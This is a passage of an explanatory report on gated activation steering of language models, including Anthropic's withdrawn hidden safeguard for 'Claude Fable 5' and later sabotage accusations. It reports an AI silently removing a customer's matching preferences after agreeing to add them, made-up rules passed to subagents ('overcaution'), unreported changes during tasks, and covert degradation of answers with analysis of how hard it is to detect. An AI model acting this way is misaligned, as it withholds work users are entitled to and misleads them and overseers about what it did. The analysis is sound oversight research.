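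Reversing the comparison switches steering on for every topic except the chosen one. This turned a general model into one that, for example, answered only health questions and refused the rest. It also refused questions on topics that the team had left out of the extraction, such as gambling and malware.

Steering was easier to limit to some topics than others. Restricting a model to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal opinions, and the team traced this to how much a topic's prompts differ in meaning from other prompts. A company would probably find it hard to steer only the answers about a rival's products, since those questions resemble questions about its own products.

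### Gates that score every token

CAST makes one yes-or-no decision per answer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a project from Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, give every token its own dose. Their method, DSAS, attaches a small classifier to each steered layer. For ordinary steering the update is

h ← h + g(h)·αv, with g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

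where training sets the vector w and the number b, and the function σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A token with h = (3, 4) gives 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. A token with h = (1, 4) gives −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12. The first token gets 88% of the push and the other gets 12%.

To train the classifier, the team collects a source set of examples that show the behaviour to steer away from, and a control set of examples that steering should leave alone. The control set matters most when the target behaviour is narrow. A gate trained only to tell harmful prompts from refusals would have seen no ordinary questions, and might open on one. The team doesn't label individual tokens, so it trains the classifier on the average activation of each example. The trained classifier then scores tokens one at a time, so the gate can open in the middle of an answer.

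The gate needs about two operations per dimension of the residual stream to score one token. Like adding the steering vector, this takes too little computation to show in response times.

One demonstration steers a model toward the word "pear". Without a gate, the word appears whatever the prompt, but with a gate trained on fruit, it appears only when the prompt is about fruit. If the word were a brand name, the same method would produce product placement that appears only where it fits. Because σ never reaches 0, such a gate never closes completely, so off-topic tokens also get a small push, which the team describes as leaving them nearly untouched.

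### Choosing which numbers to change

When a CAST or DSAS gate opens, it adds the whole vector of thousands of numbers. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAPS* that much of the vector is unnecessary, and they add two filters that pick individual residual-stream coordinates, which they call neurons.

One filter is fixed in advance. For each coordinate, the team estimates the chance that a randomly chosen toxic example has a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A chance of 0.5 means the coordinate carries no information about toxicity. With 700 examples of each kind, the filter keeps only coordinates whose chance is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

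The other filter runs at every token and compares each coordinate's current value with its typical values in toxic and ordinary text. Suppose a coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in ordinary text, with the same spread in both. Steering then changes it only when its value is above 1, because lower values are more typical of ordinary text. Changing a coordinate that already looks ordinary would not make the answer less toxic, and it would move the activations further from what the later layers normally receive.

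Fereidouni and colleagues added both filters to CAST and DSAS gates in two small models. For every method they compared, they allowed perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) to rise by at most 5% and the probability of correct answers on a knowledge test to fall by at most 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
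| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST gate | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST gate with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS gate | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS gate with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reported that DSAS outperforms CAST, but here the two are close, and CAST does better on Qwen. Part of the reason may be that Fereidouni and colleagues write CAST's gate as a test on every token, whereas Lee and colleagues ran it once per prompt. Each figure is also the best result from a range of strengths, which overstates how well all the methods would work in practice, because an operator has to fix the strength in advance.

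Removing a whole topic was harder than removing toxicity. The team steered the models away from seven concepts, such as football, babies and churches. On Gemma, the CAST gate alone cut mentions of the concept to 65% of their usual level. Adding GAPS cut them to 49% with the best-tuned steering that stayed within the budget.

### Classifiers and probes as gates

The gate can be separate from the steering mechanism. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a separate classifier to decide whether a prompt concerns shutting the model down. The software considers steering only for those prompts, trying up to five strengths and keeping the smallest one that changes the response enough. EasySteer and vLLM-Lens accept steering settings with each request, so such a classifier could run on a different machine from the model and attach the settings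 to the requests it picks.

A text classifier requires running an additional model. An activation probe avoids most of that extra computation because it is a small classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed. DSAS's gate is a probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that probes recognised conversations with a risk of serious harm about as well as medium-sized language models did, with roughly a millionth of the computation. It suggests using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a system that uses more computation.

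Companies already run probes on live traffic to catch misuse. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Probes trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones. A gate that averages over a prompt can have the same problem, because twenty on-topic tokens make up 20% of a 100-token prompt but 0.1% of a 20,000-token one.

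Anthropic also inspects activations in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Some of Anthropic's monitors now rely on these tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These systems look for misuse or misbehaviour, and Claude Fable 5's topic classifiers send flagged requests to another model. They still perform the selection step of conditional steering at full scale, and their scores could be used to switch on steering as easily as to raise an alarm.

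*Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to flag likely hallucinations before a model began its answer, then tried to correct the hallucinations by steering, which failed in all seven models. A direction that separates two kinds of activation well may have little influence on what the model writes next, which is a good reason for CAST to extract c and v separately.

### How often the gate is wrong

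Suppose 1% of a service's requests are on the chosen topic. The gate switches steering on for 90% of those requests and, by mistake, for 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would steer 900 of the 1,000 on topic and 990 of the 99,000 others. Slightly more than half of the 1,890 steered requests would therefore be off topic.

| Topic's share of traffic | Caught | False alarms | Steered per 100,000 requests | Off topic, among steered |
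|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 9,900 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1,890 | 52% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 999 | 10% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.1% | 699 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 92% |

For a rare topic, a gate's false-alarm rate matters far more than the share of on-topic requests it catches. The CAST results give a rough idea of how a real gate would perform. On Hermes 2 Pro, the gate caught at most about 85% of harmful prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 1.4 percentage points, so the gate wrongly opened on at least about that share of harmless prompts. If 1% of prompts were harmful, at least about 62% of the steered requests would be harmless.

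The usual way of tuning a gate makes this worse. Lee and colleagues chose their threshold on training data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so it suits a service where half the traffic is on topic. The GAPS formula is based on the same assumption. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an operator who expects mostly harmless text could make the filter stricter, but they did not test that. In the example with averages of 2 and 0, if the standard deviation were 1 and toxic text made up 1% of the total, the crossing point would move from 1 to about 3.3, well above the toxic-text average of 2. No single coordinate could then identify a rare topic reliably, so the gate would have to combine evidence from many of them.

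An operator might not notice this. Users complain when a gate wrongly triggers refusals, but they would have no reason to complain about a slightly warmer tone, so only the operator's logs would show how far the steering had spread. An auditor who samples prompts at random would still rarely see a steered reply, although false alarms double the number of steered replies in the 1% case.

### When the gate sits inside the weights

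In the methods described so far, the gate is extra software that runs beside the model. In November 2026, several analyses of a single experiment showed that a gate and its vector can also be stored in the model's weights, where they look like any other part of the network.

In an MIT experiment reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using a training algorithm. The small Qwen model tends to get stuck repeating itself. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The team presented this as a new way of programming a network by reasoning about its weights.

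The algebra points to something more familiar. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works it out for the part of each layer that Astra edited. That part, the MLP, computes a list of activations a, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds the result to the residual stream. Astra had run four pairs of short texts through the model, each pair a useful piece of reasoning and a looping version of it, and subtracted the averages to get a direction v. This is contrastive extraction. It then added a multiple of v to certain columns of W. If s lists those multiples, with one number for each column, the edited layer computes

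h ← h + Wa + (s·a)v

The last term is conditional steering, which adds the vector v with a strength of s·a that changes from token to token. For example, if s = (0, −2), a token with a = (3, 0) gives a strength of 0, so the term adds nothing to the stream. A token with a = (1, 1.5) gives −3, so the term adds −3v, which moves the stream away from v. Astra edited 64 columns in each of two layers, choosing the columns that pushed hardest toward looping and reversing their effect.

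Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for these columns and their strengths with a short optimisation. The optimisation looked for the s that moved looping tokens away from v by at least a set amount while moving productive tokens as little as possible, which in effect specifies a gate. With eight columns per layer, Barry's edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500 in its own runs, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit.

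Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, also argue that Astra was steering activations rather than editing weights natively. They improved on Astra's edit by training a "sensing vector" s, which sets how strongly to push on each token. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found steering without this gating. Fine-tuning a few weights of the same Qwen model mainly changed columns whose activations hardly vary. When an activation a is nearly constant, so is the push strength s·a, and the edit adds nearly the same vector to every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model gave the same accuracy.

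Ordinary networks also contain these gates. Each neuron in an MLP adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 3,584 of these neurons per layer. In the paper's tests on open-weight models, neurons steered behaviour about as well as purpose-built vectors. In *Part 1* of the same study, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, so most neurons push toward one recognisable concept at a time.

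A single weight edit of this kind cannot reproduce CAST. The edit's strength, s·a, depends only on the current token's activations and rises in proportion to them, whereas CAST applies a threshold to the prompt and keeps that decision for the whole answer. Where a weight edit does exactly match a hook that computes (s·a)v while the model runs, comparing weights files would still expose the edit, even one that changes only eight columns, like Barry's, but not the hook.

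## Steering in live products, and the Claude Fable 5 case

Several companies have offered steering to the public as a feature. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make its newest model less useful on certain requests, possibly by steering, without telling the people who sent them.

### Steering as a feature

In December 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire opened a service called Ember, which let developers steer two of Meta's open-weight Llama models on Goodfire's servers without needing the weights or a GPU. A developer searched a list of sparse-autoencoder features by description, picked one and set its value. Conditional steering, which changes one feature only when another passes a threshold, took a line or two of code. The replies came back as ordinary text, and people using the developer's product would learn of the steering only if the developer told them.

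Neuronpedia, the catalogue from which EasySteer can fetch feature directions, has a page where visitors can steer open-weight models. They choose a feature and its strength, and the page shows the steered reply next to the ordinary one. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, has offered a playground called Steer, so visitors know from the name to expect steering.

In these services, the person who requests steering knows it is being applied. Anthropic chose the feature for Golden Gate Claude, but visitors had to click to get the steered model. The Fable 5 policy was the first of these cases in which the company would choose both the change and the requests it applied to, without disclosing either in the conversation.

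### What Anthropic announced on 9 June

Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to everyone, with extra safeguards. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on another's answers), and frontier AI development. Requests in the first three areas triggered a visible intervention.

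Anthropic handled requests about frontier AI development covertly instead. In the original wording of the system card, which Willison preserved, its examples of such work were building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or specialised chips for machine learning. Anthropic had published this policy, but in a document of more than 300 pages.

The card named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on that an engine can load beside the original weights, like the adapters that Lanpouthakoun and colleagues served in vLLM. The engine can apply the add-on to one request and not the next.

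Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations depends on their share of all requests, which Anthropic did not publish. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their answers. If they were mostly large AI developers and sent 5% of all requests, it would have weakened about 0.6%.

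If the 0.03% estimate was right, the classifier wrongly flagged at most three requests in 10,000, far below the CAST gate's rate of 1.4% or more on Hermes 2 Pro. Most of the requests the classifier flagged could still have been false alarms, as with any gate for a rare topic.

Such a small share makes the safeguard very hard to find by accident. An auditor who sent 1,000 random prompts from ordinary traffic would have had about a 26% chance of triggering it at all, and would then have had one slightly worse answer among 1,000.

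### The case for limiting the model, and the case for hiding the limit

Anthropic said it was concerned about the pace of AI development. It worried that Claude would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing this rule through safeguards would avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms."

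This is an argument for limiting the model, whether or not users can see the limit. Hiding the limit needs a further argument, and the obvious one is that visible limits are easier to work around. A determined user who gets a refusal knows that the classifier fired and can reword the request until it gets through.

Suppose the classifier misses one rewording in five. If the limit is visible, the user learns the result of each attempt immediately and needs five attempts on average. Now suppose the limit is hidden and lowers the model's success rate on a task from 80% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the limit on a single wording, at the usual 5% significance level, the user would need about 80 runs with that wording and 80 with a request known to be unaffected. Testing five wordings would take several hundred runs.

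So secrecy does make steering harder to detect, but how much harder depends on the user. Several hundred runs is a small expense for a well-funded AI laboratory, the kind of customer the policy targeted, but a large one for a student or small company that the classifier flagged by mistake. Those users would also have had little reason to start testing, since they could not know that their request looked suspicious. Publishing the policy weakened the secrecy further, because any laboratory that read the card knew exactly which tasks to test.

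### The objections

Most of the anger was about the concealment. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wrote on X that degrading the model's work on machine-learning research without telling the user was "shockingly hostile and a terrible look". Other commentators accepted that Anthropic was entitled to refuse to help its rivals and objected only to it pretending to help. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

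*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the safeguard affected people trying to build or improve their own AI models, and that critics also called it monopolistic. Anthropic's safety argument and its commercial interest supported the same policy, so outsiders could not tell from the policy which had mattered more.

The researcher Will Brown raised the issue of third-party evaluators, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. If a hidden safeguard weakens a model's answers on machine-learning tasks, an evaluator testing the model on those tasks publishes a score that is too low and attributes it to the model's ability rather than the safeguard. The error matters most for tests of whether AI can speed up AI research, since those tasks look most like the requests that the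 classifier was built to catch.

The hidden safeguard was also in tension with Anthropic's own account of what could go wrong with its models. The system card's assessment of alignment risk lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" as one way a misaligned model could do damage. Under the safeguard, Anthropic would have had the model do worse work for some of those developers. Anthropic had decided on this openly, whereas a misaligned model would be acting on its own. But an engineer at one of those developers would see the same thing in both cases, a cooperative assistant that does worse work than it could without saying so. The first version of the card had a footnote in that section about the alignment properties of models with the safeguard, which Anthropic deleted in the revision as no longer relevant.

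### Two days later

On 10 June, the day after the release, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Under the revised card, published on 11 June, flagged requests about frontier AI development lead to a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a refusal, as flagged requests about biology do.

Anthropic kept the topic restriction and the classifier, but warned that users might run into the safeguard more often after the change. It also acknowledged in the revised card that it had put the classifiers' coverage ahead of their precision in order to launch sooner. Wrong flags are easier to tolerate when the limit is visible, because the affected users know they are getting a weaker model and can reword the request, complain or go elsewhere.

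### What the prototypes did to the model

The most detailed public information about how the hidden safeguard behaved is in the card's section on model welfare, which deals with whether a model might have interests that count morally. Anthropic kept a page there about the abandoned version, describing the safeguard as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic compares the behaviour to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had described in an earlier model, in which the model keeps switching between answers as it reasons. The copies also showed apparent distress, so the team tracked distress while developing the safeguard, using outward signs and probes that read the model's activations. With the version that went live, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without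 the safeguard.

Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement to the hidden version but still had some concerns about the replacement.

For detection, the prototypes are more interesting than the interviews. A crude attempt to make a capable model worse at one subject can break its reasoning in ways that anyone reading the output might notice. The launched version no longer caused extra distress, and if the thrashing also stopped, the safeguard became harder to spot, whatever the reason for the change. But the distress measurements are weak evidence of answer quality, because a calm model can still give a poor answer. The safeguard was meant to make answers less effective, so if it worked, it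 must have lowered their quality somewhere.

### What nobody outside can say

Anthropic has not said which method it used. The phrase "methods such as" does not commit it to any of the three, and it could have combined them. "Runtime modification" fits all three. The reasoning failures resemble the effects of steering a model too strongly, but a badly trained adapter could also cause them. Anthropic may therefore never have steered Fable 5's answers to customers in the strict sense, and the case is evidence only that a leading company built a system for which it considered steering suitable.

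How much the hidden safeguard worsened answers is also unknown, and no public figures compare performance with and without it. Anthropic could evidently have measured the effect, because it published that kind of comparison for its visible safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If the whole difference came from those trials, the switch lowered their average score by about 18 percentage points.

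It is also unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic tested the safeguard. The two passages of the card that describe it don't mention an outside test. Anyone who wanted to run one had about two days, and needed both prompts that triggered the classifier and a baseline for comparison. The best baseline would have been the same weights without the safeguard. Mythos 5 might have served if Anthropic had left this safeguard off it, but only the vetted partners could use that model.

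### The accusations of November 2026

On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had once done contract work for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He was so frustrated that he built an add-on to send such work to OpenAI's and Google's models instead. According to Pearl, many users in a Reddit discussion of the post described the same experience and thought the motive was to hold back competitors.

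Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied the next day that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time". He added that it had limited some research skills of its newer model, Fable 5.2, during training. More accusations followed on 27 November, and that evening Arbus posted a longer denial. He wrote that Claude had not been trained to sabotage work and that some of the circulating screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 card. *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a report from the German AI news site KIberblick, points out that Anthropic had issued no formal statement by 28 November, though Arbus wrote as "we".

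Arbus's distinction between training and serving is the important one for steering, because steering happens only at serving time. Anthropic had made the same distinction when it launched Fable 5.2. In the passage quoted by Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, it stated that it had held the model to roughly the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving language-model architectures, and that it does not alter related skills, such as ordinary machine-learning research, while the model is serving users. Across the two models, the limits on AI development have taken these forms:

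| Model | What limits it | When the limit acts | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, as launched on 9 June | Prompt modification, steering vectors, fine-tuned add-ons or similar | While answering a flagged request | Nothing in the conversation |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | A block, or a switch to Opus 4.8 | While answering a flagged request | A notice or a stated reason |
| Fable 5.2, most restricted skills | Changes during training | Always, because they are in the weights | A general statement at launch |
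| Fable 5.2, a few topics such as software for unusual AI chips | A switch to Opus 5 | While answering a flagged request | That the switch has happened |

The evidence for the accusations was uneven. Schirano reported that Claude, when confronted, admits to "a mistake" without explaining it. Breunig, who runs the company Cmpnd, argues that this proves nothing, because models almost always apologise to an annoyed user, even for a good decision. The admission is even weaker evidence of steering, because the model cannot look up how its servers are configured.

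According to KIberblick, a developer known as Astropulse compared a model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one trained for only 4,000 steps under Google's Gemini Neon. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported active decisions to slow down his tools. But the comparison covered only one project with each assistant, and the two may have chosen different methods. An audit by a second language model can find a bad decision in the code but can't establish why the first model made it.

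Xinya Du ran something closer to a controlled experiment. *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 7% after a correction to the set-up, and that the model wrote about a quarter more code. This counts against large-scale sabotage but doesn't rule out a small effect, because a real gap of 7% can easily fail to reach significance in a small experiment, and more code is not necessarily better code.

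The best-documented complaint, which had little to do with AI research, came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper. He wrote that Claude had quietly changed how his software handled members' preferences about skin colour. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) describes the audit Kozloski published, which used Google's Gemini 4 Neon and found rules in Keeper's production code that treated skin tone as a protected field. Kozloski also shared a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code. When a member marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important", the system discarded the whole entry, including the eye colour. By Keeper's count, this had happened to about 6.5% of the members who had written down preferences about looks. Kozloski also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates IQ, but was still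 collecting evidence for that.

If his account is accurate, the test shows that the code did something Keeper's engineers had not asked for. The logs he posted suggest that Claude agreed to add the racial preferences, then removed them without reporting it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Kozloski thinks Claude made up its own moral rules and passed them through its subagents, the helper copies it assigns parts of a job to. Arbus gives a similar explanation, which he calls "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it wrote for itself during a long task. The two disagree mainly about whether to call this sabotage, a distinction that may not matter much to a customer whose software silently dropped members' preferences.

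Keeper's case looks little like the June safeguard, which was aimed at people building frontier language models, whereas Keeper's case involved a dating service's matching rules. The interference also left rules in Keeper's own code that its engineers could read. A steered model could in principle write such rules, so they don't exclude steering, but nothing about the case requires steering to explain it.

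Breunig gives a more ordinary explanation for many of the other complaints. Developers now train models to carry out long tasks without asking, so the models make many decisions that nobody reviews. In his own experiments, a passing remark could lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without mentioning it. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, including some with their guardrails removed, and written instructions on scientific method largely fixed the problem. This is one practitioner's experience, but Anthropic's safeguards couldn't explain the behavior of other companies' models. Breunig also hadn't seen any accuser publish complete logs or a repeatable experiment.

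According to 凤凰网, Arbus says that overcaution is not specific to machine-learning research and also appears in Claude models that did not go through the training changes. Outsiders could test this by checking whether the models make up rules for themselves about as often in long tasks on unrelated subjects as in machine-learning tasks, and whether older models do so too.

Hidden interference with AI research is harder to test for, because Anthropic lowered some of the model's AI development skills in training and announced that it had. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 already scores below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on a benchmark of AI development. An auditor looking for secret steering would look for this pattern, in which a model is strong in general but oddly weak on one topic. The announced training would produce the same pattern, so an auditor who didn't know how much it lowered the scores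 could miss a further drop from steering.

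## What steering does to the text at low and high strength

The effect of steering on a model's text depends heavily on the steering strength α. Weak steering only shifts how often certain words appear, as in the "lovely" and "adequate" example. At intermediate strengths, the model shows the intended behaviour in fluent text, often with changes in style that the operator did not ask for. When α is high enough, the model produces repetition and nonsense that any reader would notice.

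### From one layer to the next word

A push αv at one layer reaches the last layer both directly, through the residual stream, and through the different results that the layers in between compute from it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, combine both effects in one expression for the scores that the model gives to every possible next token:

y(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

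R(α) is everything else that reaches the end of the network. LN is a normalisation step that rescales the final stream to a standard length, and W is the matrix that then turns the stream into one score per token. The model converts these scores into probabilities.

At very high strength, normalisation leaves almost nothing in the stream but the steering vector. In the toy warm-tone example, h = (2, 2, 5) and v = (3, −1, 0). The third number has nothing to do with tone, so it can stand for what the model has understood about the user's question. If we ignore R(α) and rescale the stream to length 1, the third number is 0.87 without steering, 0.70 at α = 1, 0.15 at α = 10 and 0.016 at α = 100, where the stream points almost exactly along v.

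Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a full transformer. Every later layer normalises the residual stream before using it, so R(α) stays within fixed limits however strong the steering is. At high enough strength, the model gives the same next-word probabilities for every prompt.

### Why a weak push shows so little

For moderate strengths, the analysis uses a simpler model without the normalisation or the later layers. It assumes that this model has learned its training data perfectly, that each text is about one concept, and that each concept has its own set of words. These assumptions simplify real language, but they make it possible to derive an exact formula.

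In this model a token's score is the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant. Let M(z) be token z's average log probability in the examples that show the behaviour, minus its average in the examples that don't. Since v is the difference between the averages of the same two groups, adding αv raises the token's score by αM(z). Converting scores back into probabilities gives

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

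Steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model is choosing between "fine", "glad" and "ecstatic", with M values of 0, 2 and 3 for a joyful tone. The last column of the table gives the rise in prediction loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| α | "fine" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
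| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 87.9% | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 75.7% | 20.6% | 3.8% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 51.0% | 37.7% | 11.4% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 49.9% | 41.0% | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 14.1% | 85.8% | 6.71 |

The probability of "ecstatic" rises by about a third of a percentage point at α = 0.1 and by about 30 points between α = 1 and α = 2. A small probability stays small until its multiplier becomes large, so the effect seems to start suddenly although it has been growing all along. Researchers usually measure steering by sampling replies and counting how many show the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that this measure can look flat while a word's probability is rising, because the word is still too rare to turn up in the sample.

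"Glad" rises to about 51% near α = 1.7, then falls as "ecstatic" replaces it. The paper proves that most tokens rise and then fall this way, that words unrelated to the concept peak earlier than words belonging to it, and that only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. The concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. This leaves a range, which the paper calls a sweet spot, where concept words are common but the model has not yet narrowed its choice to a few of them. The peak's position depends on the prompt, so a fixed α will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

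The team tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and flattery. For 12 prompts, they sampled 32 replies at each strength and asked another language model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. Plotted against steering strength, the concept's frequency followed an S-shaped curve in most cases. The exceptions came mainly from settings where a punctuation mark, such as a dash, became the most likely next token and the text turned incoherent.

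Braun and colleagues found the same slow start when they steered Llama models that were summarising news articles. On the smallest model (1 billion parameters), the topic score was 0.14 without steering, 0.16 at strength 1 and 0.25 at strength 2, so the second unit of strength raised it more than four times as much as the first. The sentiment score rose from −0.08 to 0.20 and then 0.79. The toxicity score stayed at zero at strength 1 and reached only 0.10 at strength 2, probably because safety training had taught the model to avoid toxic text.

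Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested stronger steering in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, for example a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that asked for one format and a user who asked for another. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of coherent replies. This rose to 39.5% at α = 5, 45.6% at α = 6 and 53.0% at α = 7, then levelled off. By α = 10 the model was repeating itself badly.

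The effect of steering varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In six of the eight versions of the conflict, the model followed the system prompt more than 65% of the time at the best strength. In the other two, steering had almost no effect. One of those two used the same pair of formats as a successful version, but swapped between system and user. An operator who tuned α on an average would steer many individual requests too strongly or too weakly without knowing it.

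### The cost of a push grows with its square

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also work out how steering affects the prediction loss. Near α = 0, the average loss rises by

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term in plain α. An unsteered model that has learned its data perfectly is already at the lowest point of the loss curve, where a small step in either direction hardly changes the height.

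In the toy table, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the gain in "glad" about seven times as large and the rise in loss about 32 times as large. An operator who lowers α therefore loses the intended effect roughly in proportion but reduces the damage much faster. This is the main reason weak steering is hard to detect with general measures of quality.

On a million tokens of web text, the loss of every model the team tested rose on both sides of α = 0, as the formula predicts. At high strengths the loss levelled off because the model's predictions no longer depended on the text. The team concludes that steering always harms overall performance, which is correct on average and under their assumptions. For a small α, though, the harm can be far smaller than the random variation in any benchmark score.

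Taimeskhanov and colleagues' result implies how the trace of steering shrinks as the push weakens, though they were not looking for the smallest detectable push. For a weak push, the rise in loss roughly equals the evidence an average word choice gives about whether the model is steered. Halving α cuts that evidence to a quarter, so a tester needs about four times as much text. In the toy example, a tester who knew both sets of probabilities exactly would need about 1,300 word choices at α = 0.1, or about 34 at α = 0.5, for the evidence to favour steering by 20 to 1. The trace never disappears, but if the push is weak enough, detecting the steering can take more text than anyone will collect.

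### What breaks at high strength

Braun and colleagues found that summaries degraded in two stages once the steering strength exceeded about 2. The model first invented facts that suited the steering. For example, a summary steered toward a cheerful tone might include good news that the article did not contain. At higher strengths, the model repeated words associated with the steering direction. Steering for sentiment produced many more invented facts than steering for readability, presumably because simpler wording doesn't call for new content. Larger models stayed coherent and accurate at strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones.

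The invented facts matter more for covert use than the repetition. A user who sees the same word twenty times knows that something is wrong, but a false detail in a summary looks like an ordinary mistake because unsteered models also invent facts. The reasoning failures in Anthropic's early prototypes of the hidden Fable 5 safeguard were more conspicuous than invented details like these.

Automatic scoring can miss even the repetition. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, the steered model appeared to follow the system prompt in 27.6% of replies, twice the unsteered rate, but 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops. The format checker had marked some of the loops as compliant, so the team labelled every reply for quality and counted only the coherent ones.

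At extreme strength, the vector determines which words the model still produces. Taimeskhanov and colleagues listed the most likely next tokens at α = 200. They included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "brilliant" and "impeccable" for flattery, and "robot" and "widget" for computer coding. Turning up the strength would be a convenient way to find out what an unknown vector is for, if it worked reliably.

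Hewitt's vector shows why that could fail, since it produced four behaviours at four strengths. Even in the toy table, the most likely word changes from "fine" to "glad" to "ecstatic" as α rises, although all three lie on one scale of cheerfulness. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for a different task. Adding them together steered the model toward a third, unrelated task.

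This counts against another common assumption in interpretability research, that adding two vectors combines their effects. Hewitt answers the objection that he optimised his vectors to behave this way by arguing that averages of activations are not obviously more natural than optimised vectors, and that optimised vectors steer better. He also accepts that some directions may act in a simple, linear way. Most of the dose-response curves above look orderly, so the sensible conclusion is that anyone who tests a vector should match the operator's strength and include any other vectors that were active.

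### Changes in style that fluency scores miss

In 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warned that steering often degrades a model's performance and that many studies measured this badly or not at all. It recommended testing steered models on small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring the change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Later work suggests that both checks miss a good deal of the degradation.

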